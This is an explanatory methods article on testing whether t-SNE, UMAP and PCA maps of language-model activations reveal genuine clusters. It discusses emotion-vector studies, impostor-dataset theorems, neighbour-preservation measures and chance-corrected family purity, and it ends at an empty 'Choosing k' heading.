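# Testing whether low-dimensional embeddings of neural network activations show genuine cluster structure

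## What a visible cluster of activations is taken to show

Each layer of a neural network turns the input into a long list of numbers, called activations. To study what a language model has learned, researchers often collect these lists for many texts, compress each list to two or three coordinates and plot it as a point. They colour the points by a category, such as the topic or language of the text. When points of one colour cluster, they usually conclude that the model has learned the category. That conclusion combines several claims, some of which need evidence that a plot cannot provide.

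### From a text to a point

A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a starting vector (a list of numbers). Each layer takes these vectors as input and adds to them. Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo (2025), in *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction*, describe the running total as the residual stream, the channel through which the parts of the network pass information to each other. An activation is the vector the network has computed at a given layer.

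The activations of LLaMa-7B, one of the two models that Ning and colleagues mapped, contain 4,096 numbers per token at each layer. Google's Gemma 2 27B has 4,608 per token at each of its 46 layers, so a 150-token story produces about 32 million numbers. The researcher therefore picks a layer and a read-out, a rule that turns a text's many token activations into one vector.

Studies differ a good deal in which tokens' activations they use. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), a study from the AI company Anthropic, averaged activations over all tokens of a story from the fiftieth onward. *Meandering on Manifolds*, a post by the interpretability company Goodfire, used the last token of each sentence. An average weights all the included tokens equally, so it directly reflects the text's vocabulary. The last token's activations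 depend more on how the sentence ends. The same texts can therefore group differently under the two methods, even before the activations are embedded in a low-dimensional space.

The last step is the map itself, and three methods dominate.

- Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the perpendicular directions along which the points spread out most and plots each point by its position on the first two or three. It tries to preserve overall spread, so a distinction that lies along a minor direction disappears from the picture.
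- t-SNE converts the distances around each point into probabilities that another point is its neighbour, then arranges the points on the page so that the page gives similar probabilities. It tries to keep close points close, and it gives much less weight to how far apart distant groups lie.
- UMAP links each point to its nearest neighbours in a graph and then lays the graph out in two dimensions. It tries to preserve these local neighbourhoods together with some of the global arrangement.

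Both t-SNE and UMAP can distort the structure of activations and produce gaps that the activations lack. Their axes also have no fixed meaning, although *SEMASIA* (2026) notes that people routinely treat them as semantic. The data may also be compressed more than once. Ning and colleagues used PCA to cut their LLaMa vectors from 4,096 numbers to 512 before they made any of their LLaMa maps.

### The emotion maps

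The maps of Sofroniew and colleagues are a good current example because the study documents each step. The team asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write short stories in which a character feels one of 171 emotions, with 12 stories on each of 100 topics for every emotion. They fed the stories back through the model, averaged the activations over the 1,200 stories for each emotion, and subtracted the average over all emotions. They also removed the directions along which activations vary most in emotionally neutral text. This left one "emotion vector" per emotion, and each vector is a point on the map.

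Sofroniew and colleagues then ran k-means, which divides points into a chosen number of groups. They tried several numbers of groups and show the result for ten on a UMAP map. One group contains joy, excitement and elation, another sadness and grief, and another anger and hostility. On a separate PCA map, the first direction tracks valence (how pleasant an emotion is) and the second tracks arousal (how intense it is). They conclude that the model represents "a variety of clusters of distinct emotion concepts", organised by valence and arousal. They call the geometry a sanity check on their vectors, and they expect that a simple embedding model would find similar structure in the stories, or even in the emotion words alone.

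The colours on the UMAP map come from k-means on the same vectors that determine the points' positions, so points of the same colour would be expected to sit together. Nobody fixed the ten groups beforehand, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 named them afterwards. The groups are uneven in size, with two members in "Playful Amusement" and 41 in "Fear and Overwhelm". Some members also seem out of place, such as "amazed" and "disgusted" in "Fear and Overwhelm" and "infatuated" in "Despair and Shame".

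Each point on the map is also an average over 1,200 stories, so the map doesn't show how much those stories vary. It could look the same whether individual stories about grief form a tight cluster or are scattered among stories about loneliness and regret.

Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, repeated the procedure on Gemma 2 27B with newly generated stories and recovered similar families. But when he reran the ten-way clustering from different random starts, about a third of the assignments changed. The average agreement between runs was 0.686 on the adjusted Rand index, where 1 means identical groupings and 0 means agreement no better than chance. This instability would be expected if the algorithm splits a continuous cloud into ten pieces, but also if it splits six real groups into ten, so the instability alone is not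 enough to distinguish the two cases.

Other papers draw the inference with less hedging. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) reports clear clusters on UMAP plots of several models and says they correspond to "distinct semantic/syntactic categories". *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) found that researchers in biology, chemistry, physics and business also use such plots, both to explore data and to confirm hypotheses, in ways that may lead to spurious readings.

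### Five claims in one picture

Suppose a researcher has sorted the texts into families (groups defined before the analysis, such as prompts on one topic). A reader who sees a map with neatly coloured clumps might then make five claims.

a. The map has groups. Inspecting the map, or running a clustering test on its coordinates, is enough to support this, but it concerns only the picture.

b. The original activations have the groups. This needs a test on the full vectors of several thousand numbers, because the projection may have created the gaps.

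c. The groups match the families. Here the researcher needs labels that did not come from the activations, and a measure of agreement to compare with what random labels would give.

d. The match is due to meaning. For this the researcher has to rule out duller causes such as text length and shared wording, either by holding them fixed or by checking how much grouping they produce without the network.

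e. The model uses the distinction. This needs an intervention: someone must change the activations and see whether the output changes.

Statistics on recorded activations can take a reader as far as (d). They cannot reach (e), however strong the result.

It is usually hard to tell whether meaning is responsible for a cluster. The story prompt in the emotion study sensibly forbade the emotion word and its direct synonyms. Yet two of the five "nervous" stories that Sofroniew and colleagues print have a character wiping sweaty palms on their jeans, and two of the five "surprised" stories have a character whose jaw goes slack. An average over 1,200 stories could pick up stock phrases like these along with the emotion. Hollowell found that much of the emotion geometry, including the families, is already present in Gemma's static token embeddings, the vectors that tokens start with before any layer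 uses context. Arousal was the exception and formed mostly in later layers. This is consistent with word choice accounting for a good part of the families.

*Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (2026) maps one dataset in several languages and reports that the texts cluster by language in the layers nearest the input and output, but mix in the layers between. Texts in different languages mostly consist of different tokens, so the clusters near the input may reflect little more than that difference.

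The emotion study supports its claim about meaning with evidence independent of the map. It used prompts that were identical except for one number, such as the dose of a painkiller that a user reports taking. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model*, a plain-language summary of the work, reports that the "afraid" vector grows more active as the dose becomes dangerous. Shared wording cannot easily explain that increase. However, this evidence concerns particular vectors and does not explain why 171 of them should fall into ten groups.

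Sofroniew and colleagues steered the model by adding emotion vectors to its activations while it chose between pairs of activities. They scored each activity with an Elo rating, as in chess. The "blissful" vector raised the ratings of the steered activities by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. The model's choices therefore depend on these directions, but steering with single vectors does not test whether anything in the model depends on the boundary between "Hostile Anger" and "Competitive Pride".

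### Shared labels without separate groups

Whether a point's neighbours tend to share its label is a different question from whether the points fall into separate groups with sparse regions between them.

Family purity, the average share of a point's nearest neighbours that belong to its own family, can be high even when the points form no separate groups. Suppose 300 points are evenly spaced along a line, and the first hundred are coloured red, the next hundred green and the last hundred blue, with each colour treated as a family. If we count each point's ten nearest neighbours, only the five points on each side of a colour boundary have neighbours of another colour. Only 60 of the 3,000 neighbour relations are between different colours, so family purity is 98 per cent, compared with about 33 per cent under random colouring. But the colours divide the line arbitrarily, and the gaps between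 adjacent points are all equal, including those at the two boundaries.

The opposite case is just as easy to build. If points form two clumps far apart and each point's colour label is chosen by coin toss, the groups are real but the labels have nothing to do with them.

Emotions could well vary continuously rather than form separate clusters. Valence and arousal are both matters of degree, and *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) also finds language-model activations organised along them. Researchers at Goodfire mapped six basic emotions in the model Llama 3.1 8B with UMAP and interpreted the result as a curved surface on which a story traces a path, whereas Sofroniew and colleagues describe clusters. Six averaged points cannot show which description is better. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) mapped several hundred vectors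 for roles that a model can play, from consultant to ghost, and described the main pattern as an axis from assistant-like to fantastical characters. Colouring the two halves of that axis differently would produce two very pure groups even if the roles varied continuously along it.

The same problem arises in brain research. *The geometry of cognition* (2026) describes recordings in which neurons had categorical, temporal or mixed responses. The neurons filled one continuous region on a UMAP map of their response profiles, with no clear separation by type. This finding also relies on a map, and *On UMAP's true loss function* (2021) warns against taking insights from UMAP at face value without experimental validation.

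Researchers can also mistake groups for a continuum. Earlier work had found that activations for the seven days of the week lie in calendar order around a circle, and some researchers took the circle to be continuous, with times of day filling the arcs between the days. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this in Llama 3.1 8B. Adding a clock time to a sentence moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, while neighbouring days lie 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as far. In 16-token excerpts of ordinary web text, the activations clustered around the seven days, and the arcs between them were empty.

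The smooth ring was a curve that researchers had fitted through seven averages. The seven groups seem to be real, and differences in length cannot explain them. But Gupta and colleagues took the activation at the weekday's own token, so each group also corresponds to a different word, and the separation alone does not show that the model has grouped anything by meaning. They also ran a steering test, which bears on whether the model uses the ring. Pushing the activation around the ring barely changed the hour the model predicted for an event, whereas pushing it along a direction outside the ring shifted the prediction by one to two hours.

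### Null hypothesis, p-value and confound

Tests of these claims use a null hypothesis, which is a precise statement of what would be true if nothing interesting were going on. For family labels, the simplest one is that the labels are unrelated to the points' positions. The p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. If only one random labelling in a thousand gives a purity as high as the real labels do, the p-value is about 0.001. This is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true. It also doesn't measure the size of the effect, since with enough points, a purity barely above chance can have a tiny p-value.

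A small p-value is evidence only against the stated null hypothesis, and that hypothesis may be false because of a confound. A confound is a property that differs between the families and also affects the activations, so it can imitate a family effect. Suppose stories about grief run to 200 tokens and stories about joy to 120, and longer texts produce somewhat different average activations. Grief stories will then have other grief stories as neighbours even if the activations carry no trace of the emotion. Shuffling the labels at random breaks their link with length as well as with emotion. The real labels will therefore match the neighbourhoods better than nearly every shuffle, and the p-value will be small because of length alone.

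## How projection to two dimensions creates, exaggerates or hides clusters

A researcher has to know whether activations form a cluster before asking what causes it. A two-dimensional map is weak evidence of whether they do, because of what t-SNE, UMAP and PCA compute.

### How t-SNE arranges the points

The neighbour probabilities that t-SNE computes from the distances go by the name of affinities. For activation vectors $x_1, \dots, x_n$, with $d_{ij}$ the distance between $x_i$ and $x_j$, Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, give the affinity of point $j$ to point $i$ as

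$$p_{j|i} = \frac{e^{-d_{ij}^2/2\sigma_i^2}}{\sum_{k\neq i} e^{-d_{ik}^2/2\sigma_i^2}}$$

The affinities around each point sum to 1. The bandwidth $\sigma_i$ controls how quickly they fall with distance. The user sets it only indirectly, by choosing a perplexity, which is roughly the number of neighbours each point should have. The algorithm adjusts each $\sigma_i$ until the entropy of that point's affinities (a measure of how evenly they spread over the other points) equals the base-2 logarithm of the perplexity. The bandwidth is therefore smaller in dense regions than in sparse ones.

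Suppose three other points lie at squared distances of 1, 2 and 4 from a point, and $2\sigma_i^2$ is 1. The point's affinities to them are then 70.5, 25.9 and 3.5 per cent, which corresponds to a perplexity of about 2.

t-SNE averages the two directions, $p_{ij} = (p_{j|i} + p_{i|j})/2n$, and computes matching affinities for the positions $y_i$ on the map:

$$q_{ij} = \frac{(1+\|y_i-y_j\|^2)^{-1}}{\sum_{k\neq l}(1+\|y_k-y_l\|^2)^{-1}}$$

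It then moves the points so as to minimise the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two sets of affinities:

$$\sum_{i\neq j} p_{ij}\,\log\frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}}$$

A term in this sum is large when two points have a high affinity in the data and a low one on the map, so separating true neighbours increases the sum much more than placing distant points side by side. The map's affinity also falls slowly with distance, so two points with a low affinity in the data have to be far apart on the map before the two affinities match. A modest difference in the original distances can therefore become a wide gap on the map. The search for a layout that minimizes the sum stops at a local minimum, so a different starting layout may lead to a different map.

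### UMAP's neighbour graph

UMAP finds each point's $k$ nearest neighbours, where $k$ is the setting called n_neighbors, and links the point to them. Zhang, Ding and Jin (2026), in *A Comparative Study of UMAP and Other Dimensionality Reduction Methods*, write the weight of a link as

$$w_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{\max(0,\; d(x_i,x_j)-\rho_i)}{\sigma_i}\right)$$

Here $\rho_i$ is the distance to the nearest neighbour, so the link to that neighbour always has weight 1. UMAP chooses $\sigma_i$ so that a point's weights add up to $\log_2 k$, which is about 3.9 for 15 neighbours. It merges the weights in the two directions into $\tilde{w}_{ij} = w_{ij} + w_{ji} - w_{ij}w_{ji}$, which one can read as the probability that the link exists.

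On the map, the strength of the connection between two points is $1/(1+a\,s^{2b})$, where $s$ is the distance between them. UMAP chooses $a$ and $b$ to fit this curve to one that stays at 1 up to min_dist, the second main setting, and then decays exponentially. Finally, it minimises a cross-entropy between link weights and connection strengths, which pulls linked points together and pushes the others apart.

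In UMAP, the n_neighbors setting changes the neighbor graph, and a low value can break one real group into fragments. The min_dist setting changes only the two-dimensional layout of that graph. A low value packs linked points tightly and leaves more empty space between clumps.

Because every point's links have the same total weight, the graph no longer records whether a neighbourhood was dense or sparse. Poorna and Cicerone (2026), in *ScaleMAP*, tested this on two artificial clouds of different sizes joined by a thin line of points. UMAP drew the clouds at the same size and compressed the line so much that it was easy to miss. This is a serious fault for anyone looking for separate groups, because the line connects the two clouds into one structure.

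### What PCA can do to a gap

PCA subtracts the mean from every vector, computes the covariance matrix and projects the points onto its leading eigenvectors, $Z = X_c W$, where $X_c$ holds the centred vectors and $W$ the eigenvectors. This projection never increases the distance between two points. An empty band across a PCA map therefore corresponds to an empty slab in the original space, so PCA cannot create a gap that was not already there. However, the gap may be tiny compared with the spread in the thousands of directions that the map leaves out.

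PCA's usual fault is hiding groups that differ only along a direction with little variance. A few very long vectors can also hide groups. Ning and colleagues found that in both GPT-2 and LLaMa, the first token of a sequence has a far longer activation vector than the other tokens. They warn that such outliers can obscure the structure among the other points under both PCA and UMAP. Rescaling every vector to length 1 is one remedy, but it discards any information in the lengths.

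### One map for strongly and barely separated data

If we add 100 to each of the three points' squared distances (1, 2 and 4), every exponential in the formula for $p_{j|i}$ is multiplied by $e^{-100}$. This factor cancels, so the affinities are still 70.5, 25.9 and 3.5 per cent. But the distances themselves change from 1, 1.41 and 2 to 10.05, 10.10 and 10.20, so the furthest point goes from being twice as far away as the nearest to being 1.5 per cent further away.

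Bergam and colleagues show that the same shift can be applied to a whole dataset. If a constant is added to every squared distance, $n$ points can always be arranged in $n-1$ dimensions to have the new distances. The shift leaves the affinities unchanged, and t-SNE uses the data only through them, so its maps do not change. As the constant grows relative to the original distances, the data approach a regular simplex, in which all points are equally far apart and there are no clusters.

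The silhouette score measures how well groups are separated. For each point, let $a$ be the mean distance to the other points in its own group and $b$ the mean distance to the points in the nearest other group. The point's score is $(b-a)/\max(a,b)$. The average over all points ranges from -1 to 1 and is near 0 when the groups are barely separate.

In Theorem 3, Bergam and colleagues take any dataset divided into groups of at least two points, and any fraction between 0 and 1. They prove that there is an "impostor" dataset whose silhouette score is that fraction of the original's, but which has exactly the same t-SNE solutions at every perplexity. Corollary 4 shows that, for two groups of equal size, one map with a perfect silhouette score of 1 is a solution for a series of datasets whose own scores cover every value between 0 and 1. They prove the same for two other common measures of separation,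 the Calinski-Harabasz and Dunn indices.

In the data that the proof of the corollary starts with, all the points in each group coincide and the two groups are a distance of 1 apart. The best map places the groups $\sqrt{e^{1/2\sigma^2}-1}$ apart, where $\sigma$ is the bandwidth. The width of the gap in the map therefore depends on the bandwidth, and so on the perplexity the user picked, even for the same data.

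Bergam and colleagues also built an impostor dataset for PBMC3k, a real dataset that describes each of 2,638 cells with 50 numbers. They shrank the squared distances between cells, added 1 to each, and constructed points with the resulting distances. The t-SNE maps of the real and impostor datasets are practically indistinguishable, even though the distances between the impostor's points are close to uniform.

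The impostor keeps the rank order of all the distances, so every cell has the same nearest neighbours in the same order as in the original data. Any statistic that depends only on which points are neighbours, such as family purity, therefore has the same value for both datasets. The silhouette score, which uses the distances themselves, drops sharply. Neither a t-SNE map nor a purity score can be used to tell wide separation from narrow.

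The theorem is about the degree of separation between groups. It does not show that t-SNE creates groups from nothing, since the impostor dataset's groups are still present in the ordering of its distances. t-SNE's invariance to adding a constant to every squared distance can even be useful, because independent noise in thousands of dimensions adds nearly the same amount to each one. When Bergam and colleagues sampled two Gaussian clusters in spaces of 250 to 4,000 dimensions, the distances became more uniform as the dimension increased, but the map still showed two clusters. For language-model activations, a clear grouping on the map with a low silhouette score in the original space could mean either weak groups or strong groups obscured by a lot of noise.

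### Small changes that remake the map

When points are all nearly the same distance apart, as they often are in high-dimensional data, tiny changes in those distances can greatly change a t-SNE map. Bergam and colleagues took 200 points that were all the same distance apart, changed the squared distances by 1 per cent or less, and obtained strikingly different maps. They also prove that any two maps t-SNE can produce can come from two datasets with almost identical distances. But they chose the changes to get the maps they wanted, so although the result shows that this can happen, it is little evidence of how often ordinary noise would cause it.

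A single extra point can also hide clusters in a t-SNE map. In one experiment, t-SNE showed both clusters in a sample of 400 points from two Gaussian clusters in 2,000 dimensions. Adding one point at the overall mean made the clusters disappear from the map. In so many dimensions, the mean is closer to most points than any other point is, so t-SNE assigns it much of their affinity. The same thing happened with 5,000 points, but the PCA map still showed two clusters. A researcher might accidentally cause something similar by plotting an average vector alongside the vectors for the individual texts that went into it.

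t-SNE showed the same weakness on language-model data when Bergam and colleagues used RoBERTa to turn 2,225 BBC news articles on five topics into vectors. Adding 220 points, each placed between a cluster centre and a handful of random articles, halved the silhouette score of the t-SNE map. Adding 1,100 distant outliers did not have this effect, because t-SNE tends to absorb outliers into the existing clusters. In a t-SNE map of a large dataset that is at least one unit across, the gap between a point and the rest cannot exceed about 3.3 times the width of the rest, however remote the point is in the data. In a sample of 5,050 financial records with 50 frauds, PCA kept most of the frauds apart while t-SNE mixed them in with the other records, and t-SNE can hide an unusual group of activations in the same way.

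UMAP showed similar but not identical faults in their experiments. Its map of the PBMC3k impostor had much the same clusters in different positions, so its insensitivity to the shift is only approximate. A likely reason is that the formula for the link weights subtracts the nearest-neighbour distance $\rho_i$, which removes most but not all of what the shift adds. UMAP was as unstable as t-SNE near the simplex. Adding a single point distorted its map less, but adding several could change the shape of the clusters considerably. It also tended to put outliers deep inside clusters, whereas t-SNE left them at the edge. Bergam and colleagues observed this behaviour on only a few datasets and offer no proofs for UMAP.

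### What the proofs in t-SNE's favour cover

Bergam and colleagues cite proofs by Linderman and Steinerberger (2019) and Arora, Hu and Kothari (2018) that if the data consist of compact, sufficiently well-separated clusters, t-SNE produces a map with those clusters visible. Arora, Hu and Kothari's result covers a broad class of cluster shapes.

These theorems give conditions under which t-SNE will show clusters that exist in the data. Someone looking at a map has to make the reverse inference, from visible clusters to the data, and the impostors show that the degree of separation in the data cannot be recovered from the map. The theorems' conditions are also demanding. According to Bergam and colleagues, Yang, Chen and Corander (2021) found real datasets with good clusters that t-SNE failed to show even after reasonable tuning, and those datasets did not meet the conditions.

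The debate over t-SNE and UMAP has been heated in biology. According to Bergam and colleagues' summary, Chari and Pachter (2023) argued from single-cell data that both methods distort the data so much, including its neighbourhoods and clusters, that they are unreliable even for exploration. Defenders reply that the methods preserve enough cluster structure to be useful for that purpose. The two positions are partly compatible, because a map that is right fairly often can be a useful source of hypotheses even if it is too unreliable to test them.

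### Measuring how many neighbours survive

The most direct check on a map is to count how many of each point's original neighbours are still its neighbours on the page. Let $N_X(i)$ be the $k$ nearest neighbours of point $i$ among the original vectors and $N_Y(i)$ its $k$ nearest on the map. The share kept is

$$O(k) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_X(i)\cap N_Y(i)|}{k}$$

Suppose a text's five nearest neighbours are A, B, C, D and E in the original space, and A, C, F, G and H on the map. The map keeps two of the five, so this text scores 40 per cent. $O(5)$ is the average score over all texts. With $n$ texts and $k$ neighbours per text, a random map would keep $k/(n-1)$ of the neighbours on average.

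Precision and recall, two measures from information retrieval, can also show how well a map preserves neighbours. Recall is the share of a point's original neighbours that are also its neighbours on the map, and precision is the share of its map neighbours that were also original neighbours. The two are equal when both lists of neighbours are the same length. If a text's ten nearest points on the map include four of its five original neighbours, recall is 80 per cent and precision is 40 per cent.

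Poorna and Cicerone ran UMAP five times on each of several datasets and measured how many of each point's 15 nearest neighbours it kept. The average was 11.9 per cent for MNIST (images of handwritten digits), 13.3 per cent for Fashion-MNIST (images of clothing) and 76.5 per cent for COIL-20 (photographs of objects). Even the low figures are far above chance, which would be about 0.02 per cent for the 70,000 images of Fashion-MNIST. But on the MNIST and Fashion-MNIST maps, most of a point's nearest neighbours are not among its nearest neighbours in the data.

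The count treats a neighbour that slipped from fifteenth to sixteenth place like one that crossed the whole page. Trustworthiness corrects for this. It looks at the set $U_i$ of points that are among $i$'s neighbours on the map but not in the data, and penalises each by how far down the original ranking it stood:

$$P = \sum_{i}\sum_{j\in U_i}\bigl(r(i,j)-k\bigr), \qquad T(k) = 1-\frac{2P}{nk\,(2n-3k-1)}$$

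where $r(i,j)$ is the rank of $j$ by original distance from $i$, $P$ is the total penalty and $T(k)$ is the trustworthiness, which is 1 for a map without such intruders. A related score, continuity, swaps the roles of data and map, and so penalises original neighbours that the map has separated.

When projection changes a point's neighbours, it can also mix labels. Poorna and Cicerone selected points whose 15 original neighbours all shared their label. On the UMAP map, 26 per cent of these points in MNIST and 40 per cent in Fashion-MNIST had at least one neighbour with a different label, compared with 7 per cent in COIL-20. A purity score computed on the map can therefore easily be too low, although people mostly worry that maps make categories look too tidy.

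Zhang and colleagues report a much lower figure, with just 3.29 per cent of 15 neighbours preserved. They used supervised UMAP, which also uses an outcome variable to build the graph. Their simulated data had 500 independent Gaussian features, only ten of which affected the outcome, and the 500 test points were not used to fit the map. Chance alone would preserve 3.0 per cent of neighbours (15/499), so the map did little better than chance. But independent Gaussian features have no groups or low-dimensional shape to preserve, so this result can't be used to estimate how well ordinary UMAP preserves neighbours in activations.

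Supervised UMAP can exaggerate how well labels separate the data. In another simulation by Zhang and colleagues, the outcome had two categories, and supervised UMAP weakened the links between points in different categories. A nearest-neighbour classifier using the resulting map misclassified 3.3 per cent of the training points but 44.7 per cent of the test points. With ordinary UMAP the error rates were 24.3 and 49.0 per cent, so the classifier accounts for part of the gap. Even so, a plot of the training points from supervised UMAP would have shown two nearly pure groups that said little about new data. A map meant to test whether activations group by family should never use the family labels.

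When a map splits a group that should stay together, the cause may be the neighbour graph or the layout. If the graph lacks the group, no layout can be expected to recover it. *Why Can't I See My Clusters?* (van der Hoorn, Arleo and Paulovich, 2025) distinguishes these causes by scoring the graph against known labels before any map is drawn. Its precision score is the share of a point's link weight that goes to points with the same label, a weighted measure related to family purity. Its recall score measures whether points with the same label connect to one another, either directly or, in the looser version, through a chain of points with that label.

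They applied this to 19,029 traces of brain fibres in eight known bundles. Two UMAP runs with identical settings produced different maps. The first split one bundle into two pieces with another bundle between them, while the second kept it whole. Recall for that bundle was very high in the graph, so the split was an artifact of the layout. Someone who had made only the first map could have mistaken the split for real structure.

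### Repeating the map across settings and seeds

Rerunning the map with other settings catches some errors. Van der Hoorn and colleagues used three well-separated clusters of 50 points each. At a perplexity of 2, t-SNE split them into many small clumps. At 5 and at 68, the graph linking the points connected each cluster and had no links between clusters. At 80, about 8 per cent of the link weight was between clusters, and at 149 most of it was. A researcher who tried only one extreme would have found the wrong number of groups.

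Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, varied UMAP's n_neighbors setting and dismissed as spurious any pattern that did not appear in every map. They studied a small language model with 16 attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. Each point on their maps is one token in its context, described by 16 "susceptibilities", which measure how closely each head is involved in predicting that token. Susceptibilities are not activations, but projecting them to two dimensions poses the same problem. The published maps use an n_neighbors of 45, and the values tested ranged from 15 to the equivalent of 8,000, which they reached by keeping one point in eight and setting n_neighbors to 1,000. Varying min_dist from 0 to 0.5 made little difference.

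This is more care than most studies take, and the rule should remove patterns that depend on one particular setting. It may also reject real clusters, since a cluster of a few dozen points is unlikely to stay visible when each point is linked to thousands of others. The rule also cannot detect an error that every setting produces.

Theorem 3 describes such an error. The impostor has the same t-SNE solutions as the original at every perplexity, so varying the perplexity cannot reveal that its groups are barely separate. UMAP made a similar error on real data when Poorna and Cicerone mapped 264,824 human immune cells. Thin bridges of intermediate cells join some of the main types, including B cells to T cells. Poorna and Cicerone confirmed the bridges by linking each intermediate cell to its two nearest neighbours in the original data, but UMAP did not show them at an n_neighbors of 10, 15,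 30 or 60. A test of stability across these settings would therefore have accepted the gap between B cells and T cells as genuine.

Rerunning UMAP with new random seeds changes the layout but not the data, so it reveals little beyond layout accidents like the divided fibre bundle. Wang and colleagues ran a stronger check by repeating their analysis on four models trained from different random starts. One of their main findings, a "spacing fin" (a protrusion of tokens that follow runs of spaces), appeared in all four models, although its tokens broke away from the main body during training in only two. The fin is therefore unlikely to be a fluke of one training run. But all four models learned from the same kind of text with the same tokeniser, and the same UMAP procedure produced every map, so any of these could still explain the fin.

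The fin is not visible in the first three principal components, which account for 98.4 per cent of the variance. Wang and colleagues conclude that the structure lies in the fourth component or beyond, and that UMAP preserved it while PCA did not. That is plausible, but the fin would also appear only in the UMAP plot if UMAP had magnified a slight difference. Their better evidence, which does not rely on a map, is that the average susceptibilities of spacing tokens change steadily as the number of preceding spaces grows. This supports a real difference among those tokens, and it looks more like a gradient than a separate group.

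### Original space, map, or both

Claims about activations should rest on statistics computed from the full vectors, after the read-out and before any reduction to two dimensions. This applies to family purity, silhouette scores and tests for gaps. The same statistics computed on the two-dimensional map describe only the map, and are useful only as a comparison to check whether the map is misleading.

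When purity is high in the original space but low on the map, the map has lost neighbours, as UMAP did with the clothing images, and the families may still be valid. The opposite pattern means that the projection created the apparent families or that the labels leaked into it, so the researcher should check whether the mapping was supervised and whether someone defined the families by looking at the map.

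Separation is harder to interpret. With t-SNE, one would expect a silhouette score of 0.05 on the activations and 0.6 on the map both when the groups are weak and when they are distinct but buried in noise, so the size of the map's score can't be used to distinguish these cases. Purity on the full vectors can't be used either, because the additive shift leaves it unchanged. It helps to test for gaps in the activations themselves, or to check whether the same groups reappear in a second set of texts.

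"Original space" also needs a definition, because many pipelines first use PCA to reduce the vectors to a few hundred dimensions, as Ning and colleagues did with LLaMa. A statistic computed after PCA will miss whatever PCA removed. Running PCA first also doesn't prevent t-SNE from exaggerating clusters. Bergam and colleagues found that it makes t-SNE no longer exactly insensitive to the additive shift, but datasets with very different separation still gave similar maps. It is safest to compute the statistic both before and after PCA. The comparison should use the same distance measure and rescaling as the map, since otherwise a disagreement may come from those differences rather than from the projection.

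## Family purity and other neighbourhood statistics

Family purity needs only a label for each text and a ranking of the other texts by distance, so a researcher can compute it on the full activation vectors without drawing a map. It goes by several names. *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone* (2026) uses "neighbor purity" for the share of a word's ten nearest neighbours that belong to its category, and *What Does Each Part of Speech Need?* (2026), a study of word embeddings, calls much the same quantity "purity@10".

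### Purity of a text, a family and a dataset

Let $y_i$ be the family of text $i$ and $N_k(i)$ its $k$ nearest neighbours, not counting the text itself. The purity of the text is the share of those neighbours that belong to its own family:

$$p_i = \frac{|\{j\in N_k(i) : y_j=y_i\}|}{k}$$

The numerator counts the neighbours in the same family as text $i$. The purity of family $c$ is the average of $p_i$ over its $n_c$ texts, and the purity of the dataset is the average over all $n$ texts. Many nearest-neighbour programs return each text as its own nearest neighbour, at distance zero. If the researcher forgets to remove it, every text counts as a match for itself, and with ten neighbours purity cannot fall below 0.1.

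For a small example, suppose each activation is a single number and eight texts lie at 0, 1, 2, 3, 10, 11, 12 and 13. Family A consists of the texts at 0, 1, 2 and 10, and family B of the rest. The texts form two clumps, each with three texts from one family and a stray from the other. With $k=2$:

| Text | Family | Two nearest neighbours | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | 1 (A), 2 (A) | 1 |
| 1 | A | 0 (A), 2 (A) | 1 |
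| 2 | A | 1 (A), 3 (B) | 0.5 |
| 3 | B | 2 (A), 1 (A) | 0 |
| 10 | A | 11 (B), 12 (B) | 0 |
| 11 | B | 10 (A), 12 (B) | 0.5 |
| 12 | B | 11 (B), 13 (B) | 1 |
| 13 | B | 12 (B), 11 (B) | 1 |

The purities add up to 5, so the purity of the dataset is 5/8, or 0.625. Each family also scores 0.625.

### Chance purity

Whether 0.625 is high depends on what random labels would give. Suppose we shuffle the labels over the texts, keeping the family sizes fixed, and look at one text and one of its neighbours. The text receives label $c$ with probability $n_c/n$. That leaves $n-1$ labels, of which $n_c-1$ are $c$, so the neighbour receives the same label with probability $(n_c-1)/(n-1)$. Summing over the families gives

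$$P_{\text{chance}} = \sum_c \frac{n_c}{n}\cdot\frac{n_c-1}{n-1}$$

This probability is the same for every pair of texts, so the expected purity doesn't depend on $k$, the distance measure or whether the texts form clumps. However, the spread of purities around that expectation can depend on all three.

In the example, chance purity is $2\times\frac{4}{8}\times\frac{3}{7}=\frac{3}{7}$, or about 0.43. For 384 nouns in six categories of 64, it is $63/383$, or about 0.164.

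A common approximation is the sum of squared family shares, $\sum_c f_c^2$ with $f_c=n_c/n$. It would be correct if a text could be its own neighbour, but since it can't, the approximation is too high by $(1-\sum_c f_c^2)/(n-1)$. The error is serious for the eight texts (0.5 instead of 0.43) but small for the 384 nouns (0.167 instead of 0.164).

In *Out-of-training properties in frozen interatomic potential embeddings are decodable*, Stepurko and Laulainen (2026) asked whether crystals with similar neural network activations also share properties such as being a metal. They studied ORB-v3 and UMA-S, two networks that predict the energies and forces in a material from the positions of its atoms. They used the approximation for 154,875 crystals, where its error is less than 0.00001.

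To compare datasets with different families, Stepurko and Laulainen rescale purity:

$$P_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{P-P_{\text{chance}}}{1-P_{\text{chance}}}$$

The corrected score is 1 when every neighbour shares the text's label, 0 when neighbours share labels as often as expected by chance, and negative when they share labels less often than that. For the eight texts, it is 0.34 with the exact formula and 0.25 with the approximation. A raw purity of 0.5 corresponds to a corrected score of 0.40 for the six noun categories, but to roughly zero for two large families of equal size.

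### Choosing k

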